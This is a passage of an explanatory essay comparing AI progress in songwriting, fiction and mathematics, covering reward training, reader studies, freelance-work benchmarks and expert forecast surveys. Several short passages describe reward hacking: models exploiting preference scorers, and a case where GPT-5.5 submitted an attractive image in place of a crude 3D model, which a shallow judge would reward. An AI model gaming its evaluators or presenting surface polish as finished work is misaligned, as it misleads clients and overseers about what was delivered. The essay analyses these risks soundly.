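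None of the blind tests described above asked experts to judge originality. Chang and Jing asked trained listeners how much they liked each melody and how beautiful, well made and expressive they found it, but a melody could do well on all four without containing a new idea. The remaining evidence is mostly individual opinion.

Those opinions are mostly unfavorable. Holly Herndon, a musician who has built her own AI models and used them extensively in her work, told O'Brien that being able to make "polished kitsch" does not mean anyone will care about the songs. Brooks, who uses the generators regularly, says most of Suno's female voices resemble Billie Eilish, Taylor Swift or Rihanna unless the user works hard to avoid it. Brooks also enjoyed Treblo's songs, in part because the voice was familiar from "Rubberz". These judges knew they were hearing machine music, which may have made them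 harsher. They were also describing typical results, and a generator that mostly produces imitations could still occasionally produce something new.

"Rubberz" has had some influence. After its success, Fenix Flexin's labelmate Tyga released 1980s-style songs made with the same program, Treblo. The style was synthpop, which people had invented some four decades earlier, and the new element was a cheap way to produce it. Brooks compares such records to the disco albums that fading stars made in the late 1970s. Tyga's songs show that Treblo has influenced how some musicians work, but not that it has given them a musical idea.

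In a better test, composers would listen to recent songs without knowing who made them and mark any idea they would like to use in their own work. If they marked ideas in machine songs as often as in songs by respected human writers, that would be early evidence of originality. Researchers would have to record all the songs with human performers, so that a strange voice did not reveal which songs were machine-made, and report how many generated songs they had rejected before the test.

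## Fiction and mathematics from the same models

The best AI-generated songs come from specialist programs such as Suno, which cannot prove theorems, so comparing AI music with AI mathematics usually means comparing two different systems. Fiction allows a fairer comparison because the general language models that solve research-level mathematics problems also write short stories. If one model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at fiction, its size cannot explain the difference.

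Differences in training could still explain a gap between a model's fiction and its mathematics. A laboratory may have given the model millions of mathematics problems and hardly any practice at stories, and outsiders rarely know the proportions. Studies of fiction are also slow because people have to read the stories, so the models tested are often older than those with the newest mathematics scores.

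### Training with a checker

Every language model starts by learning to predict text, which includes both proofs and novels. Developers then train it further by rewarding some of its outputs. In mathematics they can use a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can compute and check. A typical version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, say 16. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
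2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or tests every step of a formal proof. A solution that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
3. If four of the 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing solution is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The training program makes the passing solutions more probable and the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.
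4. The program moves on to other problems. If every attempt at a problem passes, or every attempt fails, no solution differs from the average and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems of intermediate difficulty.

Nobody has to read the solutions, so training can continue as long as there are suitable problems and enough computing power. The checker can still reward the wrong thing. If it tests only final answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

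### Training with readers' choices

Stories have no such checker, so developers use preference models trained on readers' choices, as Google did with listeners' choices of songs. The formula for songs is one version of the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Another version gives each text a positive strength, r:

probability that a reader prefers A to B = r_A / (r_A + r_B)

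If story A has a strength of 3 and story B a strength of 1, a reader should choose A 75% of the time. The scores in the formula for songs are the logarithms of these strengths.

As with songs, training then makes the writing model more likely to produce high-scoring work. Training for mathematics is similar, but a story's score is only an estimate of what people would choose. Training favors whatever raises that estimate, whether or not it improves the story. Suppose hurried readers often picked the story with the more hopeful ending. The preference model would give hopeful endings high scores, and the writing model could learn to raise its scores by putting one on every story, even when it made the story worse. A good proof checker is much harder to exploit, because an argument that passes it is nearly always valid.

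Training on an average preference also reduces variety. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. The preference model would give a plain story a strength of 1.5 and an ornate one a strength of 1, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 60%. These numbers do not show that the readers fall into two groups with different tastes. If developers trained the writing model only to produce stories with higher strength, it would write plain prose every time.

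The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model preserves some variety. If that model wrote both kinds of story equally often, the mix that earns the most after the penalty is:

plain stories for each ornate story = 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. When β is 1, the model writes 1.5 plain stories for each ornate one, or 60% plain, which matches the readers' preferences. When the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.1, the model writes about 58 plain stories for each ornate one (1.5^10), or 98% plain.

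Verifiable rewards can narrow variety too, but this matters less in mathematics, where one correct proof is usually enough.

### Do language models all write the same thing?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of sameness in real models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar these were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen responded to a request for a motto with exactly the same words.

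The researchers also asked for a metaphor about time. They described the answers as forming two main clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputed much of this. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In the paper's comparison of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so shared topic and format explain some of the similarity but not all of it.

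They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and many rarer images also appeared, such as a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Rewording the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which suggests the models can write in other ways but seldom do so by default.

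Neither study compared the models' writing with people's. Many people would probably also write that time is a river, so the evidence shows that models strongly favor certain answers, but not that they are less varied than a crowd of human writers or that preference training caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues also collected judgements from 25 people on each item and found that preference models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, as the example of plain and ornate prose would predict.

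*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) does include a human comparison, but it measures how predictable the prose is rather than how varied the ideas are. The study used a separate language model to measure how well each next token could be predicted in passages by professional writers and by four other models. For texts from the New Yorker, the human writing had a median perplexity of 22.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 22 or 23 equally likely tokens. All four models' writing was more predictable. Higher perplexity does not in itself make writing better, since random words would score higher than any novelist's prose, but a writer who always chooses the likely word is unlikely to surprise readers.

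### What general readers prefer

General readers may not mind predictable prose. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the present, and used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. When they showed 1,634 people a mixture of real and imitation poems, people classified 46.6% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence from a machine.

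ChatGPT 3.5 often failed at school mathematics. A model could therefore write short poems that at least ordinary readers couldn't distinguish from human ones, while still being far from general intelligence. This is good evidence against the claim that passing such a test requires an AGI.

A 2026 Villanova University study of short stories had a similar result. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek report on the study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on matching themes. Readers found the ChatGPT stories more absorbing and rated their quality higher. The researchers also told participants who had written the story, sometimes falsely, and stories labeled as human scored better regardless of who wrote them. In two further experiments, 905 adults read one human story and one ChatGPT story and guessed which was ChatGPT's. About 40% were right in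 one experiment and 52% in the other. Familiarity with literature helped little, but people with more experience of AI did slightly better.

Six stories are too few to represent human or machine fiction, and a different choice of human authors might have reversed the ratings. But the fantasy author Mark Lawrence got much the same result when he invited readers of his blog to judge eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories.

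Literary judges may have made the same choice without knowing it. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, readers accused three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI-generated. A detection program also classified those entries as AI-generated, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Nobody has established that the accusations are true, but if they are, AI-generated stories beat a large field of human-written ones.

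Sales figures are unlikely to show how good machine fiction is, because writers who use AI have good reason to hide it, as musicians do. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals or had their books withdrawn from sale.

### What trained writers prefer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the preferences of experts and general readers. They recruited 28 writers, mostly from American graduate programs in creative writing. The writers and three AI models received the same instructions to write up to 450 words on a specified subject in the style of a given author. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and the Nobel laureate Han Kang.

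The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then judged pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. For each pair, the judges chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style.

In the first round, the models worked only from a prompt with examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The table gives the estimated probability that a judge would choose ChatGPT's passage over the human one, as reported in Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*.

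| Judges and question | ChatGPT with a prompt | ChatGPT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Trained writers, style | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General readers, quality | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers, style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

General readers preferred ChatGPT's prose even before fine-tuning. Trained writers strongly disliked it at first, but after fine-tuning they chose it slightly more often than their colleagues' work.

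The paper itself reports odds ratios, which make the results look more dramatic. After fine-tuning, the machine had a 74% chance of winning trained writers' judgements of style, or fewer than three wins for every loss. The corresponding odds ratio is 8.16, which can be misread as eight wins for every loss. It is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the machine (about 2.9) by the odds of choosing the human (about 0.35).

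Trained writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while general readers' agreement was 0.08 and 0.12. Developers who train a preference model on general readers' choices are therefore relying on people who barely agree and whose average taste differs from that of experts.

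*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which also used 28 writers as expert judges, notes that all of them had taught writing in the United States. They were qualified to recognize competent prose, but they were not the prizewinning authors whom the models imitated. The human passages may not have been the writers' best work. One participant told the researchers that she had written hers under time pressure, as a paid task. Another was surprised by the humor and irony in the machine's writing but pointed out that she had judged excerpts rather than a novel.

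The results for individual authors show that imitating a style and writing well are different skills. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro 94% of the time for style but only 49% for quality. These figures combine both groups of judges, and only nine of the 72 comparisons for each author came from trained writers.

The study is strong evidence that a language model can write a short literary passage about as well as a trained writer when given the subject and style. It is not evidence of originality, because the fine-tuned model imitated the style of Atwood or Rushdie, much as Cope's EMI imitated Chopin.

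### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch introduced the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it is now too easy to show differences between the best models.

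Even checkable answers depend on people getting them right. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. But once a mathematician has found such an error, others can confirm it, while critics who disagree about a novel have no similar way to settle the matter.

Solving set problems is only part of a mathematician's work, because someone else has chosen the question and knows that it has an answer. Proving new theorems is closer to writing original fiction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. In October 2026 the company followed with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every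 step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean check shows that a formal proof is valid. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and then decide whether the result is interesting. They have not done this for most of the 722, so the collection is better evidence of how much apparently new mathematics a machine can produce than of how much of it is valuable.

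The comparison with fiction is also inexact. Outsiders cannot get stories from an unreleased model, none of the reader studies tested Astra, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used models from 2024. Part of the large gap between the 2026 mathematics scores and the fiction results therefore reflects progress that fiction studies have not yet measured.

### Creative work for clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests recent general models on creative work, though not on novels. It uses 240 completed freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people judged each AI version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time.

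The best agent's initial success rate of 2.5% amounted to six projects. Across all the agents, most successes were creative projects, which included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designing logos and advertisements. This fits the view that AI automates some creative work early, but the number of successes was tiny. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the agents had access to separate programs for generating images, speech and video. A successful logo was therefore partly the work of a specialist image generator, just as a song would be partly Suno's work if a chatbot sent the request to Suno.

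Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accounted for the later rise to about 16%. In one of the remaining failures described by the Center for AI Safety, a client wanted a computer model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless. How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a professional hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled musician.

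Even a high score would cover only part of a creative professional's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for success to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. A client who writes a good creative brief has already made many of the decisions, choosing the subject, the length and often the style, as the researchers did for the 450-word passages.

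### Training on rubrics and expert judgement

If fiction lags because developers cannot score it, a better scorer should help. One approach is to write down what makes a story good and have a language model apply the description. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 judges stories of about 1,000 words written by a model in training. Its instructions are to write a detailed critique first and then give a score precise enough for differences of one or two points to matter. The instructions call for logical coherence and sound technique, discourage clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and include no preference among themes.

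A judge like this can evaluate many stories inexpensively. But its instructions describe one taste, so training against it could reduce variety in the same way as training on an average preference. The writing model would also learn to avoid only the clichés the judge detects.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) rejects such judges on the grounds that language models cannot reliably distinguish good writing from bad. It uses a language model only to extract information from a story, and fixed rules then decide whether the story meets a given criterion. On the criterion "Mystery remains unresolved", a model built for writing books scored 32.2%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored below 8%. The general models did well on tests of clarity and local consistency.

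This pattern makes sense if training a model as an assistant teaches it to answer every question, which is useful in a chatbot but often ruins a ghost story. However, the developers of the book-writing model also chose the criteria, and leaving a mystery unresolved does not by itself make a story good.

The Remote Labor Index shows two more problems with automatic scoring. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The Center for AI Safety later built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers see which of two models was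 better.

Training against such a judge would be riskier than using it to rank models. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture and didn't open the 3D model would miss this, so training would reward the deception and make it more common.

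None of these methods has clearly closed the gap. The most convincing improvement came when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT to predict the text of good books, without using a rubric or a preference model.

### Why fiction trails mathematics

Models may be worse at fiction than at mathematics because fiction is harder to learn, harder for developers to score, or less of a priority for laboratories. The evidence suggests that the causes differ between short passages and novels.

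For short passages, difficulty of learning is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and the imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more published work. ChatGPT had probably learned most of what it needed from its original training, and fine-tuning mainly removed habits it had picked up as an assistant. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-made but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers had complained about worn metaphors and overexplained emotions, faults that a laboratory could probably have reduced earlier if it had made literary prose a priority. OpenAI showed some interest in March 2025, when Altman announced a model that was "good at creative writing" and posted its story about AI and grief. The Axios writer found the story technically capable but "more exercise than expression".

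Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet sustain coherence, quality and plot over many thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change. Novels take much longer to judge than shorter fiction, so developers get less feedback for the same amount of reading. This makes it hard to tell whether models write poor novels because they cannot learn to write good ones or because nobody has been able to train them properly.

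The same models also have trouble with ordinary work that is hard to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so its mathematical ability did not carry over fully to office work. The weakness in fiction may therefore be part of a general weakness at tasks without a clear test. If so, it is due more to how developers train models than to anything special to art.

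An experiment could separate these explanations. A laboratory could give one general model as much additional training on long stories as it had received on mathematics, using trained writers' choices between complete stories as feedback. Other trained writers could then compare the model's stories with new work by published authors, without knowing which were which. If the model's stories improved steadily, lack of training would be the likely cause. If they stopped improving while the judges still agreed about which stories were better, poor scoring would be a less plausible explanation, and fiction would seem harder for the model to learn.

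## What forecasters expected of music and what happened

In 2016, before today's song generators and chatbots existed, AI researchers began predicting when AI would reach creative and mathematical milestones. Some of the predicted dates are now close, so we can start to check whether the researchers expected the right things in the right order. Most of the evidence comes from three surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran with partners in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered.

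### How a survey produces a date

The surveys turn people's answers into a date in three steps:

1. Half of the respondents say in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half say how likely it is to be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs. It gives a probability for every future year that the milestone will be feasible by then. They use a gamma distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers and which allows for a very long wait.
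3. They average everyone's curves year by year. The reported date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

This date can differ from what most respondents believe. Suppose three people give a milestone a 95%, a 40% and a 15% chance of being feasible by 2035. The average is 50%, so the reported date is 2035, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, Adamczewski (2024) examined these steps using the 2023 answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. More flexible curves hardly changed the overall results. Taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean changed them more, and Adamczewski was unsure which was better.

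A single task counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone can count as met before anyone has attempted the task.

### The predictions

The table gives the key wording of each question and the dates from the first and last surveys. The final column shows how far the average forecast moved between 2022 and 2023 among people who answered with dates, leaving out the most extreme answers.

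| Milestone | Central words of the question | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Shift, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an artist | "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2027 | By 2028 | 2.4 years earlier |
| Top 40 song | "good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2027 | By 2033 | 2.6 years earlier |
| Bestselling fiction | "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | By 2033 | 6.1 years earlier |
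| New theorems | "publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 2059 | 2045 | Almost none |
| Famous open problem | "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" | Not asked | 2050 | Not asked in 2022 |
| HLMI | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 | 2047 | 12.5 years earlier |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable" | 2138 | 2116 | 37.5 years earlier |

Grace and colleagues name the six tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to take more than ten years. Writing a Top 40 song and writing a bestseller are not among them, so the forecast dates for both are 2033 at the latest. In 2022, the overall forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2164 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

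The 2016 dates for individual tasks come from small numbers of researchers. Only 38 gave a date for the Top 40 song, 41 for the imitation of an artist, 27 for the bestseller and 31 for the theorems. In 2023, each task had about 250 estimates.

In 2019 a different team ran a similar survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, 15 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, may explain the change. However, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team reworded many of the questions, so part of the change could come from the wording.

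Publications differ on the year by which the 2016 survey forecast that AI would write a bestseller. The original paper gives 2049, Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the same survey, and a scorecard in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2046. The scorecard may have used the median answer instead of the averaged curves, and 2059 looks like a mistake.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected the bestseller about six years earlier than in 2022, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The smaller shifts for the two songs could easily be chance (p = 0.10 for the imitation and 0.17 for the Top 40 song), and the forecast for theorems did not change. This pattern may have seemed reasonable because ChatGPT wrote fluent prose but failed at school mathematics, but three years later the forecasts for mathematics were the ones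 that most needed revising.

None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey tests artistic originality. The Top 40 song and the bestseller are tests of commercial success, and the imitation of an artist is a test of whether people can distinguish it from the artist's own work. The closest task is in mathematics, where the machine must also think of the theorems it proves. The surveys therefore don't show when researchers expect a machine to change music as Beethoven did.

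### How wording moved the date by seventy years

The researchers assigned people to the HLMI and FAOL questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the two forecast dates in the 2023 survey must come mainly from the questions themselves.

The gap is just as striking in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates. The median probability given for HLMI within 20 years was 30%, while for FAOL it was 2%.

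One possible cause is that people asked about FAOL had to think about difficult jobs first. They estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined automating a surgeon's work may be more cautious than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Grace and colleagues also point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption.

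People also disagreed far more about FAOL. Adamczewski found that, for both 2080 and 2100, one large group thought it almost impossible by that year and another thought it almost certain, so an average date of 2116 describes neither group well.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for dates or probabilities. For HLMI, the dates people gave put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the probabilities people gave put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

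This makes it hard to say how long before AGI the researchers expected machines to make good music. The same survey puts HLMI 19 years after the imitation of an artist, forecast for 2028, and FAOL 88 years after it. A forecaster could use the first figure to argue that musical success is a late sign of general intelligence, or the second to argue that it is a very early one. Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations and got 2073, a gap of 45 years, but he also changed the method of averaging. He found that other writers quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so the public has mostly seen the shorter timeline.

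### Songs soon, artists last

The 2023 respondents expected convincing imitations of pop stars within five years. Yet when they named the last occupations to become automatable, 39 of their answers were in arts, entertainment, sports and media. There are several ways to explain this apparent contradiction.

The category covers dancers, actors and athletes as well as composers, and someone who thinks robots will struggle to play football may have no view about songs. Only about one in 20 of the 774 people asked the FAOL questions gave an answer of this kind. Most respondents may have thought artists fairly easy to automate.

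Those who did name composers or novelists could still have expected machines to write hit songs soon, because an occupation involves more than a single task such as imitating Taylor Swift once. A composer also has to find a style, work with performers and understand what a director wants. Some respondents may also have thought that audiences would always want a human artist. The question told them to ignore advantages that come from being human, but some may not have applied this instruction to art.

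Mathematics shows a similar pattern without the apparent contradiction. Computing and mathematical occupations drew the most answers, and respondents to the same survey expected publishable theorems to be 22 years away. They seem to have regarded their own kind of work as especially hard to automate, perhaps because they understood its difficulties, or because people tend to notice difficulties in their own work that they overlook in other people's.

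### Does No. 58 count?

"Rubberz" reached No. 58 on the Hot 100, short of the Top 40. But the survey's criterion is about quality: a song "good enough to reach" the Top 40. The Music Lab experiment showed that songs of the same quality can rank very differently. Some songs that peak at No. 58 would have reached the Top 40 in a better week or with a larger advertising budget.

The rule about feasibility makes a literal reading even less suitable. A small company's program helped make a song that reached No. 58. If one of the richest AI laboratories spent a year trying to make a Top 40 song, with professional marketing, it would probably have a fair chance of succeeding. The No. 58 song is only weak evidence that the milestone is already feasible, because its success also depended on the rapper's name, his existing audience and the argument about whether he had used AI.

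A judge could instead ask how often a song would reach the Top 40 if many similar audiences heard it for the first time. The judge could reasonably call the song good enough if it would do so more than half the time. Nobody can rerun the American singles chart, but researchers could approximate this test by releasing machine-made songs and recent Top 40 songs that listeners do not know to several separate groups, as the Music Lab did with songs by unknown bands.

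In practice, scorekeepers have waited for a visible success before marking a milestone as met. Asterisk's scorecard marks both song milestones as unmet, but an AI song that was merely good enough would have been hard for scorekeepers to notice. This biases scores towards "not yet", probably more for art than for games, because a program that beats the best poker players meets its milestone publicly, while there is no record of a laboratory that could write a hit song but has no interest in doing so.

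### Does a person's prompt disqualify the song?

The Top 40 question requires the system to "output the complete song as an audio file". A prompt such as "a sad synthpop song about Los Angeles" should be acceptable, because the question does not forbid prompts and every generator needs some kind of request.

All seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023, including the famous open problem, require the machine to work without further human input. The song questions date from 2016 and have no such condition, perhaps because nobody then expected people and machines to make songs together so often. The missing condition is therefore poor evidence that the researchers meant to allow extensive help.

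Under the existing wording, the main question is whether the system made the whole song. The two producers of the Korean No. 1, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", wrote its words, so it is doubtful that the machine composed all of it, and in any case the song did not reach the American chart. Josh Fawaz's dance version of "Like a Prayer" clearly fails because the tune already existed. "Rubberz" would pass this part of the test if the producer Medasin is right that Treblo generated all of it, but the rapper disputes that.

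Choosing among many outputs is harder to classify. If a producer generates 500 songs and releases the best one, the system produced the complete song, but the producer had to select it. The survey's musical milestone requires only "a song", so one success in 500 seems to be enough. The mathematical milestone requires a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", so a program that proved one excellent theorem in 500 attempts would probably fail.

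HLMI requires machines to work unaided, so a forecaster could count a song towards the Top 40 milestone and still say it shows little progress towards HLMI.

### Which milestones can anyone judge?

Researchers could use a blind test to settle whether a machine can imitate a particular artist. Experienced fans would hear unreleased songs by the artist and an equal number of machine songs in the same style. The machine would pass if the fans did no better than guessing over a large number of songs. The main obstacles are practical, because a major star would have to lend the recordings and permit the imitation. The listening tests described earlier did not do this. They mostly compared machine songs with music by many different and often little-known artists, which is easier to imitate convincingly than the work of a star whose voice and habits the listeners know well.

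The bestseller milestone has the same problem as the Top 40 song, since the New York Times list measures sales. Writers can also hide their use of AI, so nobody can rule out that a largely machine-written novel has already been on the list. A publisher could test the milestone by releasing such a novel under an unknown name, but its failure to make the list would prove little, since most novels by unknown human writers don't make it either.

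Judging whether a theorem is publishable also takes human judgement, though less than judging music does. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but editors decide whether the theorem is interesting enough for a top journal, and reviewing can take many months. The word "today" makes the judgement harder, because journals might raise their standards if machines produced a great many correct results. A judge would then have to estimate what the editors of 2016 or 2023 would have accepted.

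An open problem is the easiest to judge because mathematicians already agree that it matters. They only need to confirm that the proof is correct and that nobody helped the machine after giving it the problem.

### The predicted order and the actual order

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 single tasks in early 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected nine to be feasible by then and that ten were. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the task was feasible, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29).

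The researchers had the general pace about right but were much less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22. Any argument that uses songs to predict AGI depends on the order of the milestones as well as the general pace. Levermore could count only what laboratories had shown in public, so some tasks he marked as unmet may already have been feasible.

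The forecasts about songs have held up reasonably well so far. Forecasters in 2016 expected both song milestones in 2027, and those in 2023 expected AI to imitate an artist by 2028, so neither milestone is overdue. Generators already produce tracks that many listeners cannot identify as AI-made, and one generated song has been on the main American chart. If researchers ran the right tests in the next two years, they could find that both milestones had become feasible roughly on time.

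The researchers were probably far too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a famous open problem in 2050. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that AI may have reached one or both milestones roughly two decades early, though mathematicians still have to check the results and editors have to judge their importance.

The order depends on how strictly one reads the questions. If a Top 40 song must reach the Top 40, machines may prove publishable theorems first, which would reverse the prediction. But if the song only has to be good enough, it may have become feasible before the theorems, as predicted. On either reading, the gap is likely to be a few years at most, far less than the researchers expected. In 2016 they expected machines to prove such theorems 33 years after they could imitate an artist, and in 2023 at least 17 years after.

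The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that machines can do creative work long before they can do difficult intellectual work. They do not support the opposite idea either, since nothing suggests that machines were late in producing songs. The researchers mainly failed to foresee how quickly models would improve at work that a program can check.

### The Marcus–Brundage wager

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Their bet gives writing a more prominent place. It lists ten tasks for AI, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing long programs without bugs. Three of the tasks require AI, with little or no human involvement, to write books worthy of a Pulitzer, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar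 and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If only the money mattered, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for these terms to be fair (20,000 / 22,000). But both men may have had other reasons to bet, such as drawing attention to the question, so the odds are an unreliable guide to what either believed.

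Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so failing just the three prize-level tasks would lose him the bet. If AI fails at both kinds of writing, he can still win only if it makes a Nobel-level discovery and completes the seven remaining tasks. One would expect AI to succeed at the discovery and fail at the writing if Sholto Douglas is right that it will earn a Nobel before a Pulitzer.

The bet avoids some of the surveys' problems. It sets how much human help is acceptable, and a panel of judges decides the outcome instead of sales figures. It also requires work of prize-winning quality rather than an actual prize, which the organizers might refuse to give to a machine. The judges will still have to decide what makes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, and people who follow literary prizes often disagree about that even after a human has won. Music is not among the ten tasks, so an AI's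 success at writing songs would not help Brundage win.

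## How far creative progress should move a timeline

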